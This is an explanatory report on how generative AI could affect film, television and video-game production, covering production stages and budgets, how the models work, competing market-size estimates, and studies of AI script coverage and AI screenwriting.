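# Generative AI in film, television and video-game production: market size, automatable stages and labour disputes

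## How films, series and games are made

Generative AI models produce new text, images, video, sound, 3D objects or code from a prompt (a written request) or from existing material. Film studios, television producers and game developers have begun to use them to draw storyboards, dub actors into other languages, alter filmed images and write game code. These tools could lower the cost of work now done by many skilled people, and writers and performers have gone on strike partly over the terms on which companies may use the tools.

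How much a generative model can save depends on the job, since software that helps a screenwriter does not help an animal handler. About 1,000 cast and crew members worked on *Sahara*, a 2005 adventure film whose confidential accounts surfaced during a lawsuit and then in the Los Angeles Times' *$78 million of red ink?*. They included ten screenwriters, a film editor, boat captains and a camel master.

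### From script to screen

A live-action film starts in development, when a producer buys the rights to a story, pays writers for drafts and looks for money. Pre-production comes next. Stephen Follows, who researches the film business, defines it as building a team and planning the shoot. Planners go through the script and list the actors, props and locations each scene needs (a script breakdown), then turn the list into a schedule. Artists draw storyboards, and larger productions also make rough moving versions of scenes (previsualisation) to plan the shots.

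Physical production covers set building and filming with actors and crew. Planning mistakes become expensive at this stage. Staging the crash of a vintage airplane for *Sahara* cost more than $2 million, but the 46-second sequence never reached cinemas because, the director said, it did not work in the context of the film. In post-production, editors assemble the footage, artists add visual effects (images created or altered by computer and combined with the filmed ones), and other specialists finish the sound, music, colour and dubbing. Distributors then bring the film to cinemas, broadcasters and streaming services and pay for the advertising. Series follow the same order, but the stages overlap, so writers may still be working on the last episodes while an editor cuts the first.

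Animation has no shoot, so the studio has to design and make everything on screen, including the bricks, weather and passers-by that a camera on a real street would record. In computer animation, modellers build each character and object, riggers give the characters a digital skeleton, animators pose and move them, and lighting artists prepare scenes for rendering, the computation that turns 3D data into finished frames. Actors usually record their lines early so that the animators can match the performance. Because each second takes so much labour, studios do much of their editing on storyboards, before any shots are finished.

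Games share that burden and require further work because the player decides where to go and what to look at. A film set needs only the side that faces the camera, while a building in a game may need all its sides, an interior, and rules for what happens when a vehicle hits it. Developers usually begin with a prototype to find out whether the game is enjoyable, then produce the game assets (the models, textures, animations, sounds and lines of dialogue) alongside the code, and then test everything together. They continue to work on an online game for years after players first get access.

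### Where the money goes

*Sahara* had a final production budget of $160 million, twice the original figure. The table groups the budget headings by stage. The amounts are budgeted, and actual spending may have differed.

| Stage | Headings in the budget | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Story and rights | 14.1 | 9% |
| Pre-production and filming | Sets and property, transport and locations, cast and extras, shooting units, production units | 89.7 | 56% |
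| Effects | Special effects | 7.3 | 5% |
| Post-production | Post-production | 10.3 | 6% |
| No single stage | General expenses such as insurance, and other costs | 38.7 | 24% |

Distribution cost another $81.1 million. Pre-production isn't listed separately, because film accountants sort costs by department. The production designer's $779,688 covered 44 weeks, but the leading actor's fee works out at only 13 weeks of filming, so much of the design money must have gone on work before or after the shoot.

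That accounting habit matters because forecasts about AI rely heavily on how spending is divided between stages. In late 2025 McKinsey's *How AI could reinvent film and TV production* put pre- and post-production at "about half of total production spending". In January 2026 its *What AI could mean for film and TV production* described physical production, including set construction, as "the majority of production activity". Both statements can be true, since physical production might take 52 percent of spending, and "activity" need not mean spending. The split can also change considerably depending on where the stages begin and end. If an analyst counts all of *Sahara*'s story, rights, sets and property as pre-production, and adds effects and post-production, the total is $55.8 million, or 35 percent of the budget. Excluding costs that belong to no stage raises the share to 46 percent.

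Differing definitions can explain most of the gap for this film, but only if pre-production is defined very broadly, in a way that contradicts the later report's own treatment of sets. Ordinary budgets look more like the January version. In *How do film budgets change as they grow?*, Follows combined 107 budgets, some leaked, and found that production took 56 to 74 percent and post-production 7 to 13 percent, with most of the remainder going to writers, producers, directors and leading actors. The consultancy Olsberg•SPI sorted spending by date in *Global Screen Production* (2020), and found that its five sample productions spent between 57 and 73 percent of their budgets during the weeks of the shoot. A $220 million film spent $158.7 million in 16 weeks.

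Films that rely on effects may come closer to an even split, and Olsberg•SPI deliberately left out huge, effects-heavy projects. New methods also shift work between stages. In a 2023 brief, the consultancy Bain described productions that do half their visual effects before filming, and warned that the traditional budget template does not properly account for digital assets. For live action in general, though, the evidence suggests that most of the money goes on the shoot and its preparation on the ground, where image-generating models can replace the least work.

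Game developers budget by people and months. Koster writes in *The cost of games* that reported development costs exclude marketing and consist mostly of salaries and overheads such as tools. Adam Brennecke, a producer at the studio Obsidian, confirmed to Kotaku Australia the rule of thumb that each developer costs about $10,000 a month, including rent, insurance and equipment. Kotaku reported that hacked spreadsheets from Insomniac, the Sony studio behind the recent *Spider-Man* games, showed planners moving staff between projects in blocks of 30. At Brennecke's rate, one block costs about $3.6 million a year.

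One small studio, Lab Zero, published its costs task by task in 2013, when it asked the public for $150,000 to add a single character to the fighting game *Skullgirls*. Its chief executive explained the sum in Engadget's *Skullgirls character crowdfunding breakdown* (2013). He told Kotaku Australia that the whole original game had cost just under $2 million.

| Stage | Items | Cost |
|---|---|---|
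| Building the character | Staff (8 people for 10 weeks) $48,000; animation and clean-up $30,000; audio implementation $5,000; voice recording $4,000; hit-boxes $2,000 | $89,000 |
| Testing and approval | Quality testing $20,000; certification by console makers $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Raising the money | Payment fees $10,500; gifts for backers $20,500 | $31,000 |

Hit-boxes, the invisible regions that determine whether a punch lands, are a small item, but a picture of a character does not include them. A picture also does not replace testing, which together with certification makes up a quarter of the cost, excluding fundraising. Staff costs work out at $600 per person per week, far below Brennecke's rate, so a larger studio would have paid more for the same work.

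*Star Citizen* is an unfinished online space game that people can already play. Cloud Imperium Games' *CFO Comment on the 2024 Accounting* lists $152.9 million of costs for the year, before capital spending. Salaries took 47 percent, overheads 24 percent, and servers, customer support, publishing and marketing another 25 percent. Under 4 percent went to outside contractors for jobs such as motion capture and music. These figures don't show how much was spent on art. Innovecs Games' *AAA Game Development Cost* puts art and animation at 25 to 30 percent of a big game's production budget, but this is a rule of thumb from a company that sells outsourced development.

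### How the models work

A language model takes in text and produces text. Software splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Developers train the model on very large amounts of text by adjusting its numerical weights so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Further training on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers makes it follow instructions. Many language models can now also accept images and sound and operate other programs. A language model can list the props in a screenplay or write code from a description of a game rule. Somebody has to check the list, because it may omit a prop even if it is fluently written.

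Most image and video generators use diffusion. During training, software spoils each picture by mixing in random noise:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

Here *a* runs from 1 (a clean picture) to 0 (pure noise). The model receives the noisy picture, the noise level and a caption, and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the noise that the software added. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes part of the estimated noise at each step, using the user's prompt in place of the caption. Most systems do this on a compressed version of the picture and expand the result into pixels at the end. A video model processes many frames together, so each frame depends on the others. Besides text, image and video models can take a reference image, a first and last frame, or a mask marking the area to change.

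The two main types of voice model are text-to-speech and voice conversion. Text-to-speech takes a script and usually a recording of the voice to imitate, sometimes only seconds long. The model turns the recording into a set of numbers that describe the speaker, generates a compressed representation of the new speech, and passes it to a decoder that produces the sound wave. Voice conversion takes a spoken performance instead of a script and changes the voice while keeping the timing and intonation. This difference matters considerably for drama because an actor still supplies the acting in voice conversion.

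A 3D generator takes text or one or more images and produces a model that a camera can view from any side. Some systems run diffusion on a compressed description of the shape and then extract a mesh, a surface of small polygons. Others first generate views of the object from several sides and reconstruct the shape from those. In both cases, the software has to generate the back of anything that the user showed only from the front. An artist may then have to rearrange the polygons so that the surface bends properly at the joints, add a skeleton, and reduce the detail. A game running at 60 frames per second has under 17 milliseconds to draw each frame, and a chair with two million polygons would waste some of that time.

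Productions need control, consistency between shots and high resolution as well as a plausible picture. A director who wants a lamp moved to the left wants the actor's face to stay the same, but running the model again with a slightly different prompt may change both. A scene also cuts back and forth between the same people in the same room, and a diffusion model that starts from new noise each time can change a scar or a row of buttons. Reference images, masks and extra training on one character reduce the problem. A full 4K cinema frame has 8.8 million pixels, nearly ten times as many as a frame of 720p web video, and colourists also want finer gradations of brightness than ordinary web video holds. Software can enlarge a small image by inventing detail, but that detail may flicker from frame to frame. Jan Lacher of the broadcaster RTL told McKinsey that tools had yet to reach "professional-grade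 resolution and consistency", and several other executives in the same interviews judged AI output below the standard of premium productions.

### Who keeps a saving

When a task becomes cheaper, contracts and bargaining power determine who benefits. A studio that finances and owns a film gets the saving directly. British production incentives also lower a studio's net costs, by refunding part of what a film spends in the country. Fortune (2026) calculated that $262.1 million of refunds left Universal with a $300 million profit on its *Jurassic World* films there, where it would otherwise have made close to nothing. Such refunds also reduce what a studio saves by using AI. If a government refunds a quarter of spending, cutting $10 million of eligible costs saves the studio only $7.5 million. The studio may then spend that saving on the film itself. One studio executive told McKinsey that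 cheaper effects make a movie look better but don't lower its cost.

Streaming services often buy from outside producers, and they have strong bargaining power. By McKinsey's count, seven buyers account for 84 percent of US content spending, while producers are numerous and buyers can see their budgets. McKinsey therefore expects distributors to capture most of the value, as they often did after earlier changes in production technology. Independent producers who are paid their costs plus a percentage fee may earn less, because lower costs reduce the fee. Producers who own the rights do better, as do those who could not have raised the larger budgets needed before.

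Effects vendors are in the weakest position because they sell the work that becomes cheaper. A vendor with a signed fixed-price contract keeps the saving on that job. At the next bid, its competitors have the same tools, so the price falls unless clients order many more shots. How much the model makers then earn depends on competition among them. Close rivals and free alternatives would hold their prices down, while a clear leader could charge more.

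Game publishers commonly advance the development money and share the receipts, as in the agreement with Atari that the publisher Fig (2023) described to investors. Under such a contract, a cheaper game puts less of the publisher's money at risk, while the developer's share of receipts stays the same and its advance may shrink. Only 23 percent of developers work with a publisher, according to hushcrasher's *How much does it cost to make a video game?*, and their budgets are three to four times larger on average. A developer that funds its own game keeps the entire saving, as does a publisher that owns its studios. For example, Insomniac's leaked plans, reported by Game World Observer, put the cost of *Spider-Man 3* at $385 million and its profit at $170 million. Cutting that cost by a tenth would raise the profit by more than a fifth if sales held.

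## How large the production market is

How much AI could save depends on how much companies spend on production, but published market sizes often measure something else. Revenue is what audiences and advertisers pay. Content spend is what studios, broadcasters and streaming services pay for programmes, including sports rights and old shows. Production cost covers only the making of new work, and sales of AI tools are what producers pay for the software. When a streaming service licenses an old sitcom, its content spend rises, but there is no new production for AI to make cheaper.

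### Revenue

The accounting and consulting firm PwC publishes a yearly forecast of entertainment and media revenue in 53 countries and territories. Its *Global Entertainment & Media Outlook 2026–30* (2026) gives a total of $3.5 trillion for 2025 and a forecast of $4.2 trillion for 2030. Most of this has little to do with making films or games. Customers paid $1.3 trillion for internet access in 2025, and PwC also counts trade shows, billboards and online betting.

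Traditional television earned $360.5 billion in 2025, 2.7 percent less than in 2024, and PwC expects it to earn $341.2 billion in 2030. Streaming revenue grew by 13.9 percent to $226.6 billion and is forecast to reach $304 billion in 2030. PwC's *Global entertainment and media advertising revenues to hit US$1.4 trillion in 2030* (2026) forecasts that cinema ticket sales will grow by 3.5 percent a year to $39.5 billion in 2030, which implies sales of about $33 billion in 2025. Most of the increase would come from higher prices, since PwC expects the number of tickets sold to grow by only 1 percent a year.

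The world games market was worth about $258 billion in 2025, an estimate based on US figures. GamesBeat's *The U.S. game industry will hit a cyclical downturn in 2027* reports that PwC valued US console and PC games, excluding multi-game subscriptions, at $20.6 billion that year, or 29.4 percent of the US games market. The whole US market was therefore worth about $70 billion, which was 27.2 percent of the world market. At PwC's growth rate of 3.6 percent a year, the world market would reach about $308 billion in 2030.

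Television, streaming, cinema and games together earned about $880 billion in 2025, a quarter of PwC's headline total. But revenue is a poor guide to production cost. PwC's *全球娱乐及媒体行业展望 2026-2030* (2026), a summary for China, describes a low-budget film, *给阿嬷的情书* ("Love letters to Grandma"), that earned nearly 2 billion yuan.

Adding up PwC's segments can also count the same money twice. PwC counts advertising inside mobile games under both games and internet advertising, and removes the overlap only from the grand total. It counts YouTube advertising under internet advertising, not streaming, so its streaming figure may fall when viewers switch from Netflix to YouTube, even if the same companies keep advertising to them.

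The research company Newzoo's final figure for the 2025 games market was $201.6 billion, about $56 billion below PwC's, according to GamesBeat's *Global games revenue breached $200B in 2025*. Newzoo forecasts $213.9 billion for 2026. Mobile games make up $121.1 billion of that, according to AFJV's *Le marché mondial du jeu vidéo devrait atteindre $214 Mds en 2026* (2026), and console games $46.9 billion, according to WN Hub's *the global games market is projected to generate $213.9 billion by 2026* (2026). PC games presumably account for most of the remaining $46 billion.

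The two firms' estimates probably differ because they define the market differently. Newzoo counts what players spend, whereas PwC adds in-game advertising and esports competition income. PwC's *Global entertainment and media industry revenues to hit US$3.5 trillion by 2029* (2025) puts advertising at 32.8 percent in 2024, apparently as a share of games revenue. The same share of $258 billion would be about $85 billion, which is more than the gap between the estimates. PwC's estimate of player spending may therefore be lower than Newzoo's, even though its total is higher.

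A single game can noticeably change the total. Game World Observer reported that Newzoo expected *Grand Theft Auto VI* to help raise sales of console games by 17.5 percent in 2026, excluding subscriptions and in-game purchases. Analysts had projected that the game would earn between $3.25 billion and $5.2 billion by the end of its first week. Newzoo forecast that the whole market would grow by about $12.3 billion, so one title could supply a quarter to two-fifths of that growth if players did not spend less on other games.

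### How the forecasts have moved

In 2025 PwC forecast that cinemas would take about $42 billion in 2029. The growth forecast it published a year later implies only about $38 billion.

PwC's games forecasts have fallen further. In 2022 it expected games to earn $321 billion by 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's *Gaming is booming and is expected to keep growing* (2022). The latest data imply about $267 billion, a sixth less. Another edition of the forecast, reported by Game World Observer, predicted that the market would pass $330 billion in 2028. The current growth path gives about $287 billion for that year.

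PwC cut its expected growth rate for games from 5.7 percent a year in its 2025 edition to 3.6 percent in its 2026 edition. Its forecast for 2029 hardly changed, at nearly $300 billion in both, because the starting point was higher. PwC had put the market at $224 billion in 2024, and its new figure for 2025 is 15 percent above that. The regional figures in Wccftech's *Games Revenue Hit a Record $201.6 Billion in 2025* suggest that, by Newzoo's count, the market grew by less than 10 percent that year. PwC therefore probably revised its past data or its definitions as well as its outlook.

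The headline total has the same problem. In 2025 PwC expected the whole industry to reach $3.5 trillion in 2029, and a year later it reported that the industry had earned that much in 2025. PwC had first said that 2024 revenue "edged towards US$3 trillion", but the newer edition's growth rate implies about $3.3 trillion for that year. The newer total includes online betting, but that adds only $79.5 billion. The two editions don't measure the same thing, so most of the apparent growth between them is not real.

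Newzoo has repeatedly raised its forecasts of games revenue. It first predicted $188.8 billion for 2025 and $206.5 billion for 2028, according to Esports Africa News' *Global games market to reach $188.8 Billion in 2025*. By November it had raised the 2025 figure to $196.7 billion (GamesBeat, *Global game revenues hit $196.7B in 2025, up 7.4%*, 2025), and the final count was almost $5 billion higher. Newzoo now expects $234.4 billion in 2028. Forecasters also disagree with one another. The consultancy BCG (2025) projected $350 billion of games revenue for 2030, some $40 billion more than PwC's figures imply. If AI changed revenue by a few percent, nobody could detect the effect by comparing forecasts like these with the results.

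### Content spend and the cost of production

Ampere Analysis, a media research firm, expects global content spending to reach $255 billion in 2026, 2 percent more than in 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Forecast* (2026). The total covers streaming services, pay television, and commercial and public broadcasters (MediaPost, 2026). Streaming services account for $101 billion, 6 percent more than in 2025, so combined spending by the others falls slightly. Ampere also collected the data for PwC's 2026 outlook, so the revenue and spending figures are not independent.

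Part of the increase comes from the football World Cup and the Winter Olympics. Most of the money spent on sports rights goes to leagues and organisers for live events, which AI cannot replace. TV Technology's *Global Investment in Media Content to Hit $255B in 2026* describes Ampere's figure as investment in "media content production". Taking that description literally and applying an AI saving of 10 percent would give $25.5 billion, much of it from sport and from shows that already exist.

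Ampere's forecasts have been steadier than those for games. Ampere first expected $248 billion for 2025, according to IBC (2025), and later raised the figure to $251 billion.

The US accounts for more than half of global spending on content, according to McKinsey, which expects American spending on original content to fall by 2 percent a year. Buyers are moving money to sport, which draws large audiences, and to licensed shows, which cost less. McKinsey's forecast leaves out any effect of AI, so production work could shrink even if no studio used the technology.

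McKinsey also estimates that about $10 billion of that original spend, or roughly 20 percent, will be open to some use of AI in 2030, which implies a total of about $50 billion that year. Working back at a decline of 2 percent a year gives about $55 billion for 2025. American content spend is about $125 billion, half of Ampere's $251 billion, so new programmes take less than half of it if the two firms count in the same way.

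Seven companies dominate US content spending, each accounting for 12 percent of it on average, and they are still merging. PwC notes that Skydance acquired Paramount, which then merged with Warner Bros. Discovery. If one such group commissioned fewer series, the effect could be larger than a year of the gradual decline that McKinsey forecasts.

The available total for production itself is McKinsey's figure of $181 billion for the "global content-creation value chain", from previsualisation to post-production. McKinsey cites its own analysis and the data firms Luminate and Omdia, but does not give a year or list what the figure includes.

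McKinsey's figure of $181 billion looks high beside the others. If US original spend was about $55 billion in 2025 and the rest of the world spent less than $125 billion on content of every kind, new programmes cost less than $180 billion worldwide, even assuming foreign broadcasters bought no sport or old shows. McKinsey's total may include cinema films, which Ampere's list of buyers does not obviously cover, or it may come from data that are not comparable. The figure is safer as an upper estimate for film and television than as a base for calculating precise savings.

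Games have no widely used equivalent, and the nearest evidence comes from publishers' accounts. *The State of Video Gaming in 2026* (Ball, 2026) covers 34 publishers outside China that do not own a major gaming platform. Their net revenue in 2025 was $59 billion, which had to cover marketing, servers, administration and profit as well as development. If development took 25 to 40 percent of that revenue (an assumption, not Ball's finding), these publishers spent about $15–24 billion on it. Spending by Chinese companies, console makers and privately owned studios would add a good deal, so the worldwide total is probably tens of billions of dollars.

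The publishers have a strong reason to look for savings. Ball found that their combined operating profit has declined since 2019, although players' annual spending rose by more than 40 percent, or $56 billion. Higher development costs could explain this, but the extra spending may also have gone to Chinese companies and platform owners outside the sample.

### Sales of AI tools

Estimates of what producers pay for generative AI are much smaller. The Business Research Company's *Generative AI In Movies Global Market Report 2026* puts sales at $0.4 billion in 2025, $0.5 billion in 2026 and $1.03 billion in 2030. The company's *Generative AI In Media And Entertainment Global Market Report 2026* covers a wider market that includes games, television, advertising and music, and puts sales at $3.16 billion in 2026 and $8.06 billion in 2030.

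One publisher thus gives two figures for the same year, one six times the other. Most of the gap must come from what each figure covers, but even the narrower market extends beyond production to marketing, film recommendations for viewers, software that predicts audience reactions and "plot twist generators". The list of leading companies includes Weta FX, a visual-effects company. If its fees for AI-assisted shots count as sales, the estimate includes some of the production cost that AI is supposed to reduce.

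Analysts also have to decide how much of the revenue from multipurpose software to count as generative AI. Studios use generative features in Adobe's editing and effects programs, for example, but an Adobe subscription also covers other tools. A screenwriter who pays for a general chatbot raises a similar problem, since the chatbot company may not know that the customer works in film. A tool that a studio builds for itself produces no sale. Reasonable analysts could make these choices differently and reach very different estimates.

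The Business Research Company charges at least $4,490 for each report. Its free descriptions define the markets but do not explain how the firm measured them, and their examples are weak. As an example of current product development, the film report's description cites two video tools that the AI company Runway presented in May 2023. The wider report's description cites the purchase of Cambridge Semantics, whose software organises and connects business data. This evidence is too limited to support a growth forecast as precise as "26.4%" a year.

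Half a billion dollars in tool sales is about 0.3 percent of McKinsey's $181 billion. AI's effect on production could be larger than that share, because the price of a tool may be much lower than the cost of the labour it replaces. Competition could even make sales fall while use rises. Tool sales are therefore a bad measure of how much production work has changed, though they can help investors judge the prospects of software companies.

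The table collects the totals. "About" marks amounts that follow by arithmetic from a source's other figures.

| Quantity | Amount | Year | Scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, all entertainment and media | $3.5 trillion; $4.2 trillion | 2025; 2030 | World, including internet access and online betting | PwC |
| Revenue, traditional television | $360.5 billion; $341.2 billion | 2025; 2030 | World | PwC |
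| Revenue, streaming | $226.6 billion; $304 billion | 2025; 2030 | World, without YouTube advertising | PwC |
| Revenue, cinema tickets | about $33 billion; $39.5 billion | 2025; 2030 | World | PwC |
| Revenue, games and esports | about $258 billion; about $308 billion | 2025; 2030 | World, including advertising in games | PwC figures in GamesBeat |
| Players' spending on games | $201.6 billion | 2025 | World | Newzoo, in GamesBeat |
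| Players' spending on games | $213.9 billion | 2026 | World | Newzoo, in AFJV |
| Content spend | $251 billion; $255 billion | 2025; 2026 | World, including sport and licensed shows | Ampere, in MediaPost |
| Original content spend | about $50 billion | 2030 | US | McKinsey |
| Film and television production | $181 billion | Not stated | World, previsualisation to post-production | McKinsey |
| Games publishers' net revenue (a ceiling on their development costs if they do not run losses) | $59 billion | 2025 | 34 publishers, without Chinese companies and platform owners | Ball |
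| Sales of generative AI for films | $0.5 billion; $1.03 billion | 2026; 2030 | World, including marketing and recommendations | The Business Research Company |
| Sales of generative AI for media and entertainment | $3.16 billion; $8.06 billion | 2026; 2030 | World, including games, advertising and music | The Business Research Company |

### If viewers move elsewhere

AI could affect revenue as well as costs. If it lets small teams make films and series that look expensive, audiences will have more to watch but no more free time. Some viewing would then move from television and streaming services to open platforms such as YouTube, where anyone can publish. McKinsey calculated that if these platforms captured another 5 percent of US film and television viewing hours, established distributors would lose $13.2 billion of revenue and the platforms would gain $7.5 billion. Total revenue would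 fall by $5.7 billion because open platforms earn only about 57 cents for every dollar a distributor would earn from the same viewing.

A loss of $13.2 billion would be painful but not ruinous. PwC's *US Edition* (2026) projects that American streaming revenue will grow from $113.3 billion in 2025 to $157.5 billion in 2030, so the loss would equal about 18 months of expected growth.

The shift in McKinsey's scenario is small compared with the recent decline in film and television viewing. McKinsey reported in late 2025 that film and television made up half of US video viewing, down from 61 percent in 2019. Five percent of that half is 2.5 percentage points of all viewing, which is what film and television have lost about every 16 months, on average, since 2019. The scenario's loss would come on top of this decline, but it would be difficult to separate viewers who left because of AI from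 those who were leaving anyway.

McKinsey's calculation appears to assume that revenue falls in proportion to viewing. This is reasonable for advertising, but a subscriber who watches one evening less each week still pays the full monthly fee. Advertising provides 19.4 percent of streaming revenue worldwide, according to PwC. If viewers watched 5 percent less and nobody cancelled, a service with that mix would lose about 1 percent of its revenue. The bigger loss would come later, when households noticed how little they used the service and cancelled. PwC already reports "subscription fatigue" in Australia, Spain and South Korea.

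Lost revenue would also reduce production budgets. Global content spending equals about 43 percent of television and streaming revenue. If US distributors kept to that ratio, losing $13.2 billion in revenue would reduce their content spending by about $5.6 billion. New productions might take a disproportionate share of the cuts, since sports rights contracts often run for years. Crews could lose work because of AI even at studios that never use it.

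Distributors can recover some of the loss by following their audience. PwC cites the BBC's 2026 agreement to make programmes specifically for YouTube and the French broadcaster TF1's agreement with Netflix. Michael Porter, an industry expert whom McKinsey interviewed, also argued that owners of well-known stories and characters would have a relatively higher chance of success in a market saturated with content. McKinsey considers gradual changes to existing production methods more likely than a wide spread of professional-grade tools.

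China is an early example of this effect. PwC reports that cheap, frequently released short dramas made with AI have drawn viewers away from services that show full-length series. It expects Chinese streaming revenue to grow by 2.78 percent a year, less than half the worldwide rate. However, PwC does not measure how much viewing time shifted because of AI, and the Chinese market was already mature and full of other short videos.

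### Does the $60 billion projection hold up?

McKinsey also considers a more radical change, in which AI leads to new kinds of entertainment and new ways of distributing it. It looked at the shifts from stage plays to cinema, from scheduled television to streaming, and from long videos to short ones. Revenue from the older form fell by an average of 35 percent in the five years after people widely adopted the newer one. Applying the same decline to revenue forecasts, McKinsey projects that about $60 billion a year could change hands. It presents this as the least likely of its three scenarios.

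The $60 billion and $13.2 billion figures are not comparable because the two scenarios evidently start from different totals. The $60 billion is 35 percent of $171 billion, whereas the viewing calculation implies revenue of about $264 billion, if revenue is proportional to hours viewed. Adding the two figures, or treating the larger as a continuation of the smaller, would be a mistake.

Recent television revenue does not fit the 35 percent pattern well. A 35 percent fall over five years is a decline of about 8 percent a year. Traditional television revenue fell by 2.7 percent worldwide in 2025, and PwC expects it to fall by only about 5 percent in total by 2030. Even US viewing hours of scheduled television fell by just 4 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, according to McKinsey. The comparison is imperfect because PwC's total includes countries where streaming arrived late, and McKinsey may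 have measured a different period or a narrower group of companies. Still, television is the best-documented of McKinsey's three examples, and it shows that an older medium can keep most of its revenue long after a popular rival appears.

Revenue can also move between technologies without leaving a company. Disney owns both television channels and streaming services, so it may keep a household that switches from one to the other. PwC's forecasts for television and streaming revenue add up to $587 billion in 2025 and $645 billion in 2030. An estimate of television's losses will therefore overstate the damage to companies that own both.

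The choice of examples also raises the average. McKinsey studied ten innovations, but the 35 percent comes from three cases in which a new form replaced an old one. Home video gave people more ways to watch films and created a market for films that never reached cinemas. Computer-generated imagery did not displace the studios either, and the average Hollywood blockbuster budget grew by 30 percent over two decades. If AI is mainly a production tool, home video and computer-generated imagery are better precedents.

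Broadcast television offers only weak support for the projection. McKinsey links it to a 38 percent drop in the number of US cinemas, but that drop happened between 1930 and 1957, at an average of less than 2 percent a year. The period begins with the Great Depression, well before most homes had a television, and the number of cinemas doesn't measure their revenue.

The projection also has no start date, because the five years begin only once AI use overtakes the existing technology. That can take a long time. Industrial Light & Magic, the effects company behind *Jurassic Park*, had existed for nearly two decades when the film led Hollywood to adopt computer-generated images widely.

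## Scripts, storyboards and planning

Producers have been quicker to try generative AI in development and pre-production than Hollywood was to adopt computer-generated images. Executives told McKinsey that this work is less technically complex than later stages and less risky to experiment with. A storyboard panel only has to show the crew what to film, so it doesn't need the resolution of a finished frame. *CineVision* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a storyboard system that makes images of 960 by 536 pixels, about 6 percent of the pixels in a 4K cinema frame. The audience never sees these images, so errors such as a sixth finger do no harm. Actors may speak generated dialogue on screen, however, and writers' contracts set conditions on such material.

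### Reading submitted scripts

Production companies and agencies pay readers to write coverage, a short report that summarises a script, assesses it and recommends whether to take it further. A language model can produce the same kind of report from the script alone. Agents and assistants at the talent agency WME use a program called ScriptSense to sort submissions, according to RightsTech's *Hollywood Script Readers Fear AI* (2025). Erik Barmack, a producer who used to run Netflix's international originals, estimates in *AI Script Coverage* that AI saves his small company about three hours per script. At ten scripts a week, that is 1,500 hours a year, or roughly three-quarters of a full-time job. His estimate does not come from a timed trial, and the company saves that time only if the reports are accurate.

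AI-generated script coverage is sometimes badly wrong. A reviewer for the filmmaking website No Film School tried a coverage service called Quilty and found that it got whole set pieces wrong. An executive who hasn't read the script can't spot such errors.

The Hollywood news site TheWrap ran the scripts of four well-known films through Quilty. The highest score, 71, went to *Christy*, a boxing drama that grossed $2.3 million. *Barbie*, which grossed $1.44 billion, got 70, the Oscar-winning *Sinners* 69 and *Die Hard* 63. Four hand-picked films can't establish an error rate, and a human reader might not have foreseen those results either, since ticket sales also depend on casting and marketing. Still, the scores would have given a buyer little help in predicting that *Barbie* would far outsell *Christy*.

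AI readers may also rate AI writing more highly. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's scores with those of human judges, with authorship hidden from both. The model gave human-written stories lower marks, and on some measures it gave every AI-written story the same mark. If the same bias applies to scripts, a screenwriter who drafts with AI could have a better chance of being approved by an AI reader than one who doesn't.

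The research survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) found that models' judgements match people's well for rankings of story-writing systems, but only weakly to moderately for individual stories. Studios have to decide on individual scripts, so AI coverage is safer for summarising and sorting them than for rejecting them. Someone still has to read the promising scripts and check a sample of the rest.

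### Writing and revising scenes

In 2022 researchers introduced Dramatron, which expanded a one-sentence idea into characters, a plot and dialogue. Some of the same researchers later built Fabula at Google DeepMind. In Fabula, the writer enters a premise and a language model drafts a plan giving each scene's events and setting, and what the audience should learn and feel. The model then divides each scene into beats, short exchanges of up to about ten lines in which something changes, and writes the lines. The writer can edit the plan, the beats or the script and regenerate the rest (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026).

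The team interviewed 18 experts and held three-hour sessions with 25 writers, one of whom had also given an interview. Participants generally liked the structure more than the prose. One called the tool "not great at dialogue" but "really good at setting scenes". When a writer revised scene 3 so that a character ended up locked away, scene 6 still showed the character free. Another found that every rewrite changed the whole structure, and the developers later added a way to lock parts of the plan.

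One playwright said reviewing the generated versions took longer than writing a scene from scratch. The sessions had no control group, the team recruited participants partly through personal contacts, and Fabula then ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced. Better models may write better dialogue, but a writer will still have to choose among versions and follow each change through later scenes.

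### Blind comparisons with professional writers

*Beyond Direct Generation* (Lei, Zong et al., 2025) tested AI screenwriting on 32 scenes from four Chinese television series. Its two-step system expands an outline into prose that describes only what an audience could see and hear, then converts that prose into a screenplay. More than 20 professional screenwriters scored every version without knowing its source. On a 12-point scale, the professionally written scenes averaged 9.75, the two-step system 8.06, Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.95 and Claude Sonnet 4 6.69.

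The researchers, most of whom work at Alibaba, describe their result as 83 percent of human level. This is one score divided by the other, not the share of the writing that is done. On their scale, 8 is "good", 9 and 10 are "excellent", and only scenes scoring 11 or 12 are ready to use. The models also received an outline, character profiles and earlier events, which the researchers had reconstructed from the finished scripts, so human writers had already decided what would happen.

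In a study of literary prose, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitated 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions and sample excerpts. In a second condition, the researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

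| Readers | How the AI learned the style | Chose AI for quality | Chose AI for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Instructions and excerpts | about 27% | about 29% |
| Trained writers | Training on the author's works | 58% | 74% |
| General readers | Instructions and excerpts | about 57% | about 51% |
| General readers | Training on the author's works | 70% | 80% |

The rows for instructions and excerpts are derived from the published odds ratios, which can make a preference look stronger than it was. For example, the odds ratio of 8.16 for trained writers' judgements of style corresponds to choosing AI 74 percent of the time.

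Extra training clearly improved the short passages. The training and 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, compared with $25,000 for a human manuscript of that length, but the $81 excludes the work of turning raw text into a book. General readers barely agreed with one another about quality, so their majority preference is weak evidence of what any one reader would enjoy.

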